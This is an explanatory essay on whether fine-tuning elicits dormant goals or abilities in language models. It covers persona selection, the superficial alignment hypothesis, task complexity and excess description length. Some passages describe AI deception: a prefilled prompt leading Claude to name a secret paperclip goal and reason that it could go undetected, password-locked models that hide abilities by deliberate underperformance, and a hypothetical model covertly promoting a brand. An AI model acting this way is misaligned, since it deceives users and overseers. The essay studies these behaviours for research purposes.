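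A goal may also lack precise content. Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at flies or at small black dots, given that the two usually coincide. Belrose and Pope think there is no exact answer, because real representations are fuzzy. Similarly, fifty dialogues about Corvane's kitchen appliances fit either a goal of promoting Corvane or a goal of promoting whichever household brand is most famous. A reductionist would not expect the model to have one of these goals rather than the other before it meets a case where they differ.

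Belrose and Pope count the philosopher Daniel Dennett as an ally, though Lederman and Mahowald cite him as a leading interpretationist. Belrose and Pope's view is close to interpretationism, but an interpretationist thinks that a system whose behaviour fits the pattern really has the goal, and that citing the goal explains what the system does.

The breadth of the change in the Corvane model is hard for reductionists to explain. Separate heuristics for checklists, stories and code should have needed separate training, so a common cause seems likely. Belrose and Pope can reply that a network trained on data that illustrate a goal will behave as if it had a similar goal, without containing a goal slot. They add that a slot would be inefficient, because the network would have to retain information relevant to every goal it might be given. They acknowledge that it is an open question which patterns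 will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

The argument that generality takes too many resources is weaker for language models than for systems built to do one task. A network has to model people with all kinds of goals to predict human writing, so pre-training requires much of this generality anyway. Marks and colleagues call the simulation of personas a sort of "meta-agency" that training can adapt to particular goals and beliefs. If they are right, pre-training produces something like a goal slot, but the goals in it belong to the characters the model simulates.

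### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, base their account of AI assistants, the persona selection model, on this idea. During pre-training, a network learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional machines. Post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a product, then refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Users mainly interact with the Assistant, and its traits largely explain what the product does. Marks and colleagues compare discussing the Assistant's psychology to discussing Hamlet's, which makes sense even though Hamlet isn't real.

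The account predicts that training will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond to the prompt with the rewarded reply. Someone who recommends Corvane in all fifty of fifty conversations is probably a Corvane salesperson or enthusiast, and either might mention the firm's boxes to a person who is moving house.

The networks' internal activity provides some evidence for this. Marks and colleagues cite Lu and others, who found a direction in this activity that tracks how much a network is behaving like an AI assistant. The direction also exists in the base versions of the same networks, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters. Marks and colleagues caution that representations surviving from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

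In the most stringent version of the idea, fine-tuning amounts to conditioning, in the sense used in probability theory. A base model implicitly spreads its probability over hypotheses about who is writing. Training on a reply favours the hypotheses that predicted it, much as evidence does in Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × P(reply | salesperson) / P(reply | neutral assistant)

Suppose the model starts with odds of one to a million that the Assistant is a Corvane salesperson. Suppose a salesperson would always recommend Corvane, and a neutral assistant would do so one time in five. If the dialogues count as independent evidence, each one that recommends Corvane multiplies the odds by five. After nine such dialogues the odds are about two to one, and after fifty they are nearly 10²⁹ to one.

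On this view, training can be very fast even if the model had no dormant goal. The model only needed to give the character a tiny probability beforehand. We also can't infer much about that initial probability from the speed of training. If a rival firm's salesperson started with odds a hundred times lower, training would need only three more dialogues to reach the same result.

Marks and colleagues think the conditioning view is somewhat too strong. Conditioning would only redistribute probability among hypotheses the base model already has, but post-trained networks have some internal features with no counterpart in the base model. These suggest that the network also learns something new during post-training, though one study put them at under 1 per cent of features.

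### Author, character and network

Even if the Assistant has goals, the network that simulates it might have other goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about where agency lies. Agency here is roughly the capacity to prefer some future states, reason about consequences, and act to bring the preferred states about.

At one extreme is the view that the network has goals of its own, possibly quite alien ones, and plays the Assistant to serve them, like a shoggoth (a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction) wearing a mask. On this view, "the network has the goal" can be literally true. If it had a dormant goal of selling Corvane's products, the network would be hiding that goal behind a neutral Assistant.

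At the other extreme is the view that the network is like an operating system or a simulation engine, which runs the characters but has no goals of its own. Saying that the network wants to sell kettles would then mistake a character's goal for the network's. A goal could still be dormant on this view, because the network might already portray the Assistant as someone who is secretly loyal to Corvane but has had no occasion to act on that loyalty.

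The router view falls between these extremes. Post-training might give the network a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play, and this mechanism could pursue something that none of the characters wants. Marks and colleagues imagine a network trained to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could do this by switching from a well-informed character to one whose knowledge ends in 2020, which would mislead the user even though neither character lies. A network could promote Corvane's kettles in a similar way, by answering appliance questions as a character who sincerely likes Corvane. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be crude, and its aim to be fairly predictable from the post-training.

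Another human-like character might also be playing the Assistant, as an actor plays a role. Or the network might be continuing a story in which a helpful assistant turns out to be an unwitting sleeper agent, as in *The Manchurian Candidate*. In the second case, the Assistant would have no plan to change sides. Either an implied author would have the goal in advance or nothing would.

| View | Who would have the Corvane goal? | Is "the network has the goal" true? | What would a dormant goal be? |
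|---|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | The network | It can be | An aim hidden behind a neutral Assistant |
| Router | A mechanism that chooses characters | Only in a thin sense | A rule for switching characters that no prompt has yet triggered |
| Actor | A second character, who plays the Assistant | No | An aim this character hides while in role |
| Narrative | An implied author, or nobody | Unclear | A turn in the plot that has not come yet |
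| Operating system | The Assistant | No | An aim the Assistant has had no occasion to act on |

Some philosophers doubt that a character can have goals at all. Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting companion people seem to meet in a chatbot is an illusion, partly because different data centres might process different steps of one conversation. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the character emerges from the exchange between user and model, so it can persist even if several machines contribute. On their interpretationist account, its mental states are real if people need to ascribe them to predict the conversation efficiently.

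Keeling and Street do not think every character has goals of its own. In a game of Dungeons & Dragons, knowing what the Ruthless Queen wants helps to predict the play, but the minds of the two players explain it more simply. The comparison suggests that a character's claim to have its own goals depends on whether a player is controlling it. The Assistant's goals may therefore be pretence if the network is a shoggoth, which resembles a player. The Assistant has a stronger claim to goals of its own if the network is a simulation engine, because then there is no player.

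Chalmers also attributes the quasi-desires to virtual entities, each held together by a conversation's memory, and not to the network. If he is right, the entity that would want to sell kettles does not exist until a conversation begins. The weights could still be disposed to produce entities with that goal, but this would be a higher-order disposition, not a dormant goal of the network.

There is evidence both for and against the view that personas fully account for a model's agency. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a computer file. They see this as evidence against strong shoggoth views, since a network with its own goals might also show them outside conversations. But networks with no pre-training have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone,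 so agency can arise without personas. Marks and colleagues think heavier post-training might produce more agency of this kind, although they had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

*ANIMASK* (2026) measures this more directly by replaying forty stories from books and scripts, with six models playing the characters. The assigned personas stayed present throughout, but the plots drifted from the originals towards similar outcomes. When the researchers removed the persona at individual decisions, the model's default behaviour already covered most of what the persona required, and it constrained the character where the two differed. A prompted persona therefore does not fully control what a model does. But the default behaviour might itself be that of the Assistant character, so the result doesn't establish that the network has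 goals apart from its characters. *ANIMASK* also leaves open whether fine-tuning a persona into the weights would loosen these limits.

### The paperclip confession

Marks and colleagues report a result that could easily be mistaken for the discovery of a dormant goal. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the beginning of its private reasoning for it. They wrote that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal, and stopped just before saying what the goal was. The model continued by naming making paperclips as its goal. It then reasoned that nobody would detect this goal unless it raised the subject, and gave the user an ordinary, harmless answer.

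An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would have encouraged this goal. They conclude that the network models the Assistant as an AI, and so generated a plausible secret for it based on the AI characters in its pre-training text.

The observation is good evidence of a represented goal, because the model could supply the goal, connect it with secrecy and write a reply that fitted both. It is poor evidence of a dormant one, because the researchers had already stated in their opening words that a secret goal existed, and the model supplied only its content. In this respect the prompt resembles "You are a Corvane salesperson" with the firm's name left blank.

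An interpretationist would ask whether the paperclip hypothesis predicts anything else, such as a preference for steel wire when the model advises a factory on what to buy. Someone who follows Keeling and Street might say that the character wanted paperclips for the length of that conversation. Neither would infer that the network had wanted them before it began.

The completion also does not show that Claude Opus 4 had no secret goal. A model with a hidden goal of selling kettles might still write "paperclips" here, because fictional AIs usually confess to something like that. If the same opening reliably produced "selling Corvane's products", that would be stronger evidence of a hidden goal, since Corvane is not a cliché of stories about AI. Even then, the model might only have learned from some document that AI assistants favour Corvane.

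### The coin-flip test

The second observation is harder to dismiss as fiction, because the prompt does not mention a secret goal. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in the user's voice that offered two tasks and left the choice to a coin flip. Heads meant working out the probability of rolling seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to calculate how to poison a city's water supply for maximum harm. They cut the message off just after the coin landed and had the network continue it.

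Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Earlier tests by Anthropic had found that the dice problem was among its most preferred tasks and the poisoning program among its least. The researchers paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones and assigned heads and tails both ways, making fifty versions. The post-trained model favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task in many of them, so a general bias towards the word "heads" cannot explain the result. The base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50 per cent.

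The network was completing the user's message, which it rarely does in post-training, so the Assistant's preferences affected text outside the Assistant's own lines. This is the kind of success that matters to an interpretationist, because the hypothesis that the model prefers harmless tasks correctly predicted its behavior in an unusual situation that the researchers could specify in advance.

The base model's result suggests that this preference was not active before post-training. The preference may still have been present but dormant, since a dormant preference would also leave the odds even until something triggered it. Researchers could investigate further by prompting the base model with sample conversations featuring a helpful, harmless assistant, followed by the coin flip. If the odds shifted, the prompt alone would have produced the effect, without any change to the weights. Even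 then, the conversations might have activated a dormant preference or simply supplied a character who has one.

The test also doesn't show who has the preference in the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues give three explanations. On the shoggoth view, the network has acquired preferences that mirror the Assistant's. On the narrative view, it has learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits now affect everything the network writes, including the lines it writes for other speakers.

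A simpler mechanism might explain at least the poisoned water example. Post-training may have taught the network to avoid text that leads towards serious harm, whoever is speaking. Marks and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no conversation around it. Such a filter would make heads more likely even if there were no preference about which task comes next. A fairer test of preference would use pairs of equally harmless tasks, one of which the Assistant likes better.

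The same method would work for the Corvane model. A user's message could say that heads means buying a Corvane kettle and tails means buying one from its closest rival. A tilt towards Corvane before the fifty dialogues would be evidence against the view that the goal was absent, provided the researchers had first ruled out that the model favoured Corvane merely because its name is more common in the pre-training text. A tilt that appeared only afterwards would suggest that the training had affected more than the Assistant's own recommendations, but it could not show whether the network, the Assistant or the story now favoured Corvane.

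## What does the superficial alignment hypothesis claim, and how can it be measured?

Researchers can study a model's abilities before fine-tuning more easily than its goals, because they can score abilities with tests. The best-known claim about where a model's abilities come from is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. According to the hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pre-training, and alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use when replying to people.

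Zhou and colleagues used "alignment" to mean the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. Because the word more often refers to giving AI systems acceptable aims, Vergara-Browne and colleagues write instead that developers "adapt" a model to a task. A subdistribution of formats is roughly a manner of writing. A base model can continue a text as a forum quarrel, an encyclopedia entry or a patient answer to a question, and on this hypothesis fine-tuning mostly makes it write the patient answer. Zhou and colleagues inferred that a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a model.

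### Few examples, few parameters and prompting alone

To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 answers themselves, and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. People then compared the model's replies to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They rated the model's replies as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43 per cent of cases. They also tended to prefer the model's replies to those of a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

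A second line of evidence is how few numbers the training has to change. In the most extreme case, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes). Each number sets the strength of a fixed random pattern of changes to the model's weights, and many layers share the same numbers. This raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76 to 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. But the model had already been post-trained, and Morris and colleagues mention that the pre-training data for Qwen models may have included similar problems.

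The result also depended on reinforcement learning, since supervised fine-tuning of 13 numbers reached only 83 per cent. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training pushes a model to learn every detail of a demonstration, relevant or not, whereas a reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit of information per attempt.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, found a related difference when they planted secret numbers in the answers of some training examples. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 per cent of the information in the two-digit secrets. Reinforcement learning stored none of it, because the model rarely or never produced a secret by chance and so never earned a reward for one. Small gains in reinforcement learning therefore fit the idea that it brings out what a model can already do, but supervised fine-tuning can add new information.

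Developers can also turn a base model into a usable assistant without changing its weights. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* with a prompt containing general instructions and three sample exchanges. With strong base models, the results matched or surpassed those of some fine-tuned versions. The researchers also checked how base models ranked each token in a fine-tuned model's reply, given the text before it. The base model ranked the token first 77.7 per cent of the time and in its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. The two models' choices differed mostly on words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

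Those percentages somewhat overstate how similar the two models are. At each step the base model received everything the fine-tuned model had written so far, so the comparison measures how well it continues a good answer that another model has started. The two models differed most in the first few tokens, which can affect the entire rest of the reply.

Changing how tokens are chosen can also help. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) had a base model write an answer, rewrite it from a random point, and keep or discard the new version depending largely on the probability the model assigned to each version. Repeating this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of competition problems from 49.6 to 74.8 per cent, close to the 78.5 per cent it reached after reinforcement learning. The procedure used no examples, training or answer key, but it generated about nine times as much text.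 This is strong evidence of latent capability, since only the model's own probabilities guided the choice.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues from results like these that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability that a model never acquired in pre-training.

### What the critics found

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, took the hypothesis to imply that a small number of examples would bring a model to its best performance on a task. They fine-tuned models from three families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps. Scores kept rising, roughly as a power law:

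*P* ∝ *D*^(1/*k*)

Here *P* is the score, *D* is the number of examples, and *k* is a constant that depends on the model and task. If *k* were 3, eight times as many examples would double the score.

They then sorted the models' mistakes. Formatting errors largely stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis would suggest, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew. They concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

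Their other comparison casts doubt on the original evidence. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The first copy scored 14.7 per cent on GSM8K and the second 46.5 per cent. Yet GPT-4o, comparing their replies to the same problems, chose the first copy's reply 84.4 per cent of the time and the second copy's less than 1 per cent of the time. Evidently, a judge asked which reply is better can favour a pleasant manner over a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues relied on preferences, mostly people's, so their result is better evidence about the manner of a model's replies than about its ability.

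A later experiment separates form from reasoning more sharply. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a small base model on eight three-line sums with wrong answers, such as 655 + 115 = 26, then trained it by reinforcement learning on GSM8K. It reached 69.3 per cent, against 35 per cent for a model trained only by reinforcement learning and 60.7 per cent for one first fine-tuned on the full set of correct solutions. The eight sums could not have taught the model arithmetic, so they must have helped by teaching it how to lay out an answer. The size of the gain is less certain, because eight *correct* sums led to only 60.9 per cent.

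Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model's last layer turns the earlier layers' output into a score for every possible next token. They trained only this layer of a base model to imitate the fine-tuned version's choices, and counted whatever the model could learn this way as superficial.

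Changing only the output layer was enough for safety. The base version of Llama-2 7B gave harmful replies to 66 per cent of dangerous requests, while the fine-tuned version and the base model with the new output layer gave none. On GSM8K, the base model scored 3.7 per cent, the base model with the new output layer 14 per cent, and the fine-tuned version 23 per cent. In one problem about a bakery, the model with the new output layer set out its working step by step, as the fine-tuned model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

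One can also accept that pre-training supplies the abilities but reject the word "superficial". Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares a base model to the chassis and engine of a Formula 1 car. A good team makes the car much faster over a season by working on everything else. On this view, post-training extracts and amplifies behaviour that the base model already contains, but the gains are large and go well beyond style, and more data usually increases them.

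### Task complexity

Much of this disagreement arises because nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace these words with a quantity, the length of a computer program. (*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* develops another measure based on information theory.)

They define a task *T* by its possible inputs and outputs, the probability of each input, and a rule that scores each answer. In grade-school mathematics, the inputs are word problems and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score on the task is its average over inputs drawn with those probabilities. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is then the length, in bits, of the shortest program *P* that reaches the target:

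C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

This program must be self-contained. To reach 90 per cent on word problems, it would have to include everything needed to understand English, plan a solution and do the sums, so it would presumably be very long. It could be much shorter if it had access to a trained model. If θ stands for the model's weights and P_θ for a program that can use them, the conditional complexity is:

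C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Suppose the shortest self-contained program that scores 90 per cent on a task were eight billion bits long, and the shortest one with access to the model were 8,000 bits long. The model would then contain 7,999,992,000 bits of information about the task at that level of performance.

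This information can't be negative, because a program can ignore the model. It also can't be much greater than the length of the shortest program that reproduces the weights, because a self-contained program can include the model.

Finally, a model is (*b*, δ)-adaptable to a task if some program of at most *b* bits gets it to the target score:

C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that a pre-trained model is adaptable to many complex tasks of practical interest with a small *b* and a high δ. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide what counts as small or high, so they report the best score they can reach at each length.

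The definitions extend Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure of the information in a string of symbols, equal to the length of the shortest program that prints it. Task complexity allows for many inputs and imperfect answers.

### Turning data, adapters and prompts into programs

Each of the three kinds of evidence becomes a way of writing a short program, which consists of a Python script and whatever the script needs to adapt the model.

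| Evidence | What the program contains besides its script | How that part counts towards the length |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | Compressed training examples, on which the program fine-tunes the model before using it | The compressed size |
| Few changed parameters | The trained numbers of an adapter | Usually 16 bits for each number |
| Prompting alone | A compressed prompt, which the program places before every question | The compressed size |

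The compression uses the model's own probabilities. If the model gives a text probability *p*, arithmetic coding can store that text in about −log₂ *p* bits. A text with a probability of one in 1,024 takes about ten bits, and more probable texts take fewer. A good model therefore shortens the program both by needing less instruction and by making that instruction easier to compress.

The length also depends on what is counted. Vergara-Browne and colleagues exclude Python and its software libraries. Switching to another programming language provably changes every task's complexity by no more than a fixed constant, but that constant could exceed the length of a very short program. Readers therefore need to know what was counted to interpret the shortest lengths. The length also excludes the work of finding the program, so an adaptation that takes few bits may still take a long search.

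The length of any program that performs a task is an upper bound on the task's complexity, which is the length of the shortest such program. No general method can find the shortest program for every task, so there could always be a shorter one that nobody has tried.

Some of the bounds are probably loose, especially for adapters. Tan and colleagues trained LoRA adapters to memorise random sequences. In their main experiments, the adapters stored about 2 to 3.4 bits per trained number, far below the 16 bits usually counted towards the program length. An adapter file may therefore be several times longer than its information requires.

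The self-contained complexity C(T_δ) is harder still to estimate, because that requires finding a short program that solves word problems without any pre-trained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore do not estimate I(T_δ; θ), which would directly measure how much information about the task a model already contains. Subtracting one upper bound from another wouldn't give a bound on it either.

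As a control, the same methods were applied to Olmo3-7B with random weights, before any pre-training. The best score on GSM8K was 1.1 per cent, compared with 67.6 per cent for the pre-trained model. The short programs therefore succeed only because of what the model learned in pre-training.

### The measured lengths

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three pre-trained models: SmolLM3, Olmo3-7B and Olmo3-32B, which have 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Without adaptation, the models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2 per cent. Another program, of 3,992 bits, raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4. BLEU measures similarity to human translations on a 100-point scale.

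Most of the 4,358 bits are ordinary code. The scripts for the prompt and data methods take between 2,832 and 3,704 bits, which leaves roughly 650 to 1,530 bits for the prompt or examples that adapt the model. That is very little for a gain of more than 40 percentage points. Much of the gain probably comes from getting the model to format its answers properly, given what Raghavendra and colleagues found about format errors.

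Raising Olmo3-32B's score by another six points, to 78.4 per cent, took a program some 275 times longer. At about 1.2 million bits, that program was the size of a single photograph. Even the largest programs did not score substantially higher. In general, prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, fine-tuning on a subset of the data at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest.

Post-training greatly reduced the program length each model needed to get close to its best score. The pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, and 25 million on IFEval, which tests instructions that software can check, such as writing only in lowercase. The pre-trained SmolLM3's score on GSM8K stopped rising only at about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference to either model's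 scores. Post-training also raised the best scores, in SmolLM3's case from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent on GSM8K.

The figure of 50 billion bits is a loose upper bound. It matches the size of a complete new set of weights for SmolLM3 at 16 bits each, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues put their largest training dataset at only about 30 million bits. A program more than a thousand times shorter than 50 billion bits could in principle produce the same weights by storing the dataset and repeating the training.

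They interpret the drop in required program length after post-training as a measure of how much post-training surfaces knowledge from pre-training. The pre-trained model could already perform well, but only with a long program. After post-training, a short program was enough.

However, the post-training data for both models included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the drop, and they also tested translation and logical inference to separate this effect from other causes of the drop. The post-training data was also large, about 180 gigabytes for Olmo3-7B. A short program for the post-trained model shows that the weights now contain most of what the task requires, but not how much of that was there before post-training.

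### How far this answers the critics

Raghavendra and colleagues objected that a few examples do not bring a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition includes the target score, so the same task can be easy at a target of 72 per cent and hard at 78. On that definition, one would expect scores to keep rising with more data. They give the same answer to a similar objection from Nathan Lambert.

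The reply is fair to the original hypothesis, which predicted only that a small set of examples would tune a model "sufficiently". But the reply also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because without a fixed *b* and δ, no single measurement could disprove the claim that "many" tasks need only a "small" program.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues disagree with Chen and colleagues, arguing that retraining the output layer is just one way of adapting a model, and a poor one. When they tried it on Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate. The output layer of Llama-2 7B, for instance, has about 131 million weights, or about two billion bits at 16 bits per weight. They see no reason to count only changes to the output layer as superficial when a prompt of a few hundred bits can do more.

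The output layer therefore can't be used to test how much information adaptation adds. Chen and colleagues' results still help show which parts of a network have to change. Refusing dangerous requests required a change only at the last step, whereas correct arithmetic seemed to depend on earlier layers.

Raghavendra and colleagues' point about new knowledge is harder to answer, because a short program can still contain something new. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's pre-training data ended. One event was that "Flowers" by Miley Cyrus was Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. A sentence stating this takes at most a few hundred bits. With that sentence in its prompt, a model could answer questions about the song in many wordings and languages, a task that would be very complex without a model. The model would count as adaptable with a small *b*, even though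 the decisive fact came from the program. A short program therefore shows that the model supplied most of the information for a task, but the most important information may still have come from the program.

Task complexity also measures tasks, not goals. Suppose the task is to answer a set of shopping questions by recommending Corvane. The length of the shortest program that scores well would be the number of bits needed to get those recommendations on those questions. It wouldn't show whether the model was already disposed to promote Corvane, or whether it would also do so when writing a story or code.

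## Does evidence of a latent ability show a latent goal?

When a little training greatly improves a model's performance at a task, researchers often conclude that the model already had most of the ability. This inference works because a few examples contain too little information to teach the ability. But a few examples can easily convey a goal, so the same inference doesn't show that the Corvane model had its goal before the fifty dialogues.

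### Abilities hidden on purpose

Nobody can check whether fine-tuning an ordinary model brought out an old ability or taught a new one, because nobody knows for certain what the model could do beforehand. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities they knew the models had. They trained capable models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned these password-locked models without the password and measured how much of the hidden ability returned.

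On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the latent ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a model learns less from such a short answer. Reinforcement learning often worked without demonstrations, but only if the locked model sometimes produced a good answer to reward.

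When Greenblatt and colleagues locked one model's abilities in both code and mathematics, demonstrations from one subject also unlocked the other. This usually happened even when each subject had its own password.

A lock added by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to remove with more fine-tuning. To check, the researchers trained small models from scratch with the lock in place, on a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples, though still not many. Even so, an ability that researchers have just trained into a model may be easier to bring out than one hidden for some other reason.

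Their definition of having an ability also matters for goals. A model has an ability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform the task well, and a prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't effectively supply the ability. In a test of whether a model can translate French words, asking it to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary isn't.

### Measuring how much a model had to learn

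When nobody has planted the ability, researchers need another way to tell elicitation from teaching, such as looking for the smallest change to the weights that brings the ability out. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) closed up to half the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one by training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters. Closing 95 per cent of the gap took thousands or tens of thousands. Because the parameters were chosen at random, the result can't depend on having found special ones that control the ability.

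*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* instead measures how much information a model takes from its training data. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model. Alice has some questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends Bob the answers one at a time, using the model's probabilities to compress them. After each answer, they train their copies on it in the same way. At the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, so the bits she sent were enough to produce it.

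Some of those bits went on details that the training never made predictable, such as which of two equally good words an answer happened to use. To remove them, one subtracts what the same number of new answers would cost under the final model. What remains is the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th of n questions and answers, and θᵢ₋₁ are the weights just before the model trains on that pair. The loss ℓ of an answer is −log₂ of the probability the model gives it, and L_test(θ*) is the average loss of a new answer under the final weights θ*.

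A toy model from the same work helps explain why a single example can have such a large effect. Suppose a learner is considering 1,024 equally likely rules, each of which predicts a different answer to the first question. The correct answer has a probability of one in 1,024, so Alice needs ten bits to send it. That answer eliminates every rule but one, and the learner then predicts all later answers perfectly. The EDL is 10 − 1 × 0, or ten bits. Ten bits are enough because the learner already had all 1,024 rules and only needed to find out which one was correct. If the training answers were random, nothing the model learned from them would help it predict new ones, and the expected EDL would be zero.

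*Bits That Count* reports that, in experiments with real models, eliciting an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large fraction of a model's best performance. The experiments covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and several other kinds of task.

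Besides the total, two other measurements can help distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one. According to *Excess Description Length*, the average gain per example falls steadily as the dataset grows when training elicits an ability. When training teaches one, the gain may rise at first, because a task can require several pieces of knowledge and a model that has only some of them can't yet generalise. Small adapters also start to do markedly worse than full fine-tuning at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation, and above one bit per parameter for teaching.

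The best evidence that these signs are reliable comes from an intervention in which the researchers taught models a skill, such as multiplication, before training them on a task that required it. The amount of information needed to learn the task fell by a factor of about ten to a hundred, so training that had looked like teaching now looked like elicitation. As with the passwords, the researchers knew the models had the ability because they had trained it into them.

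EDL has limits even for abilities. It depends on the training procedure, and it measures how much better a model predicts but not how the model does so.

### The same task in small and large models

Whether training elicits an ability or teaches it depends on the model as well as the task. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning three sizes of one model on as few as 29 worked examples of reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved little or got worse. Since the examples were the same, the largest model must already have had something the smaller ones lacked.

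In chess, small models can learn a good deal from the training data alone. Fauber (2024), in *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, fine-tuned models of 28 and 125 million parameters on between 1,000 and a million examples, and the models learned to propose legal moves and solve chess problems. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) introduces KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter model that can only do chess puzzles but beats recent open chess-trained language models on beginner-level ones. Because KinGPT has no general skills for training to bring out, training seems to have taught it to solve the puzzles.

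*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) explains that the pre-training data for GPT-4 and its smaller relatives included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher. This gave them a head start on the same kind of puzzle, and the larger models solved more puzzles before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on easy puzzles improved their average score but not their score on hard ones, as one would expect if it mostly helped them use what they already knew. GPT-4 and KinGPT may therefore have acquired the ability to find correct moves in quite different ways.

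The chess case also gives a first reason to separate abilities from goals. The games in pre-training recorded what the players did, whereas solving a puzzle requires finding the best move. A model that predicts strong players well has much of what it needs to find either the best move or a terrible one. Someone could presumably fine-tune it to lose on purpose with almost as little training as it would take to make it win. Both results would depend on the same knowledge of chess, and neither would show that the model had been trying to win or lose before fine-tuning.

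### A goal takes few bits to name

We can estimate the EDL of the fifty Corvane dialogues in the earlier Bayesian example, counting only the choice of brand. The odds started at a million to one against the Assistant being a Corvane salesperson, and a neutral assistant would almost never recommend Corvane fifty times in a row. The model therefore gave that sequence a probability of about one in a million, so Alice would need about 20 bits to send all fifty choices. By the end, the model would assign Corvane a probability near 1 each time, so nearly all 20 bits count as EDL.

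Twenty bits is very little information, so on size alone the training would count as elicitation. But it elicited the ability to write what a Corvane salesperson would write. The 20 bits selected the salesperson from the many characters the model could already portray, much as ten bits selected one rule from 1,024.

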